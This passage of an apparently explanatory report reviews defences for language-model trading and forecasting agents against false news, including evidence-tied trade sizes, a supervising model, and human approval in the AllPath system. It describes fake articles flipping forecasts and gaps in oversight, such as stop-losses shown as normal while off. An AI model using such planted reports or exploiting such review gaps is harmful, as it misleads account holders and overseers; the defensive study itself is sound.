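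The limit also has to apply to the event as a whole, not to each report about it. Otherwise six posts about the same fire could each justify selling 13 shares, and the agent would sell nearly everything without any better evidence. The program therefore has to recognise which reports are about the same event and which of them are copies.

Some systems already flag weak evidence but have no rule for acting on it. In Zhang and Stadie's rebuild of Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, the supervising model flagged in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor could replace the average forecast only when its confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. Zhang and Stadie suggest automatically giving less weight to an event with only one source. This rule would need no extra model calls, but they did not test it.

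### Waiting for a person

Human approval requires a person to approve the agent's decision before an order is placed. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a trading agent that has traded pretend money at live market prices since August 2026. Ordinary code monitors the positions and limits the size and number of orders. Each night a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the trading rules. It can't place orders during this review, and code prevents it from giving itself more authority.

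For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve every change that came out of the nightly review. The operator approved four of the model's six proposals and rejected the other two, although both had passed all the code's checks. Both would have meant buying more semiconductor shares after a rise, which the operator thought was cyclical and would reverse. A person can therefore stop a trade for a reason that isn't written into the software, though the study can't show whether the operator was right.

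Those six decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and one took more than three days because of a weekend. The AP hoax was over in about six minutes, so an approval queue that slow would have protected an account even if the operator never suspected a hoax, because the price would have recovered before anyone reviewed the order. The same queue would also have delayed a sale after a real disaster until most of the fall was over. However, the six decisions were about trading rules, and a person might respond faster to an urgent order.

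For the next five weeks the nightly changes took effect without approval, and the code let through all 56. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically after about eight days. Zhang and Li interpret this as human oversight that still happened, but later. Late review works for a rule that hasn't yet caused a bad trade, but it can't undo a sale made a week earlier.

Twelve stock orders also went through the approval queue, and the operator approved 11 of them. This could mean that the orders were good or that approval had become a habit. Human review depends on what the screen shows. For several days, all four of AllPath's active strategies were in draft status, so their stop-losses were off, but every page showed them as normal. The operator eventually found the problem by hand.

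AllPath is one system with one operator, who is also the first author of the paper about it. Zhang and Li did not test it with false news, and nobody had real money at stake. The paper is useful evidence about how long approval takes and what a person may notice, but not about how many hoaxes approval would stop.

### Tested and untested defences

The table separates defences that researchers have tested against false reports from those that have only been proposed or tested in other ways.

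| Defence | What researchers have done | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| List of accepted publishers | Lu and Zhang blocked false articles from unknown outlets, but articles with a listed outlet's name still flipped 77% of forecasts | Whether it works once publishers sign their articles |
| Filter that judges the text | Tested on forecasting systems | Whether it holds up as fakes change |
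| Removing copies | Tested on models that judge claims | Effect on trading decisions |
| Aggregator | Tested on one trading agent | Response to true, urgent news |
| Independent second source | Simulated, without a program that finds or checks the source | How well a real program can judge independence |
| Acting only on claims the company has signed | Proposed | How much true news it would miss |
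| Trade size tied to evidence | Proposed | Attack success and false-positive rates |
| Less weight for single-source events | Proposed | Attack success and false-positive rates |
| Human approval | Used in AllPath, without false news | How many false reports people would stop |

Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt evidence-based trade sizes before aggregators or second sources, because a size limit needs only one extra check and a small change to the agent's output. This is plausible, since the other two defences use up the minutes when news is worth trading on. But the first defence customers receive would then be one whose effect on false reports nobody has measured.
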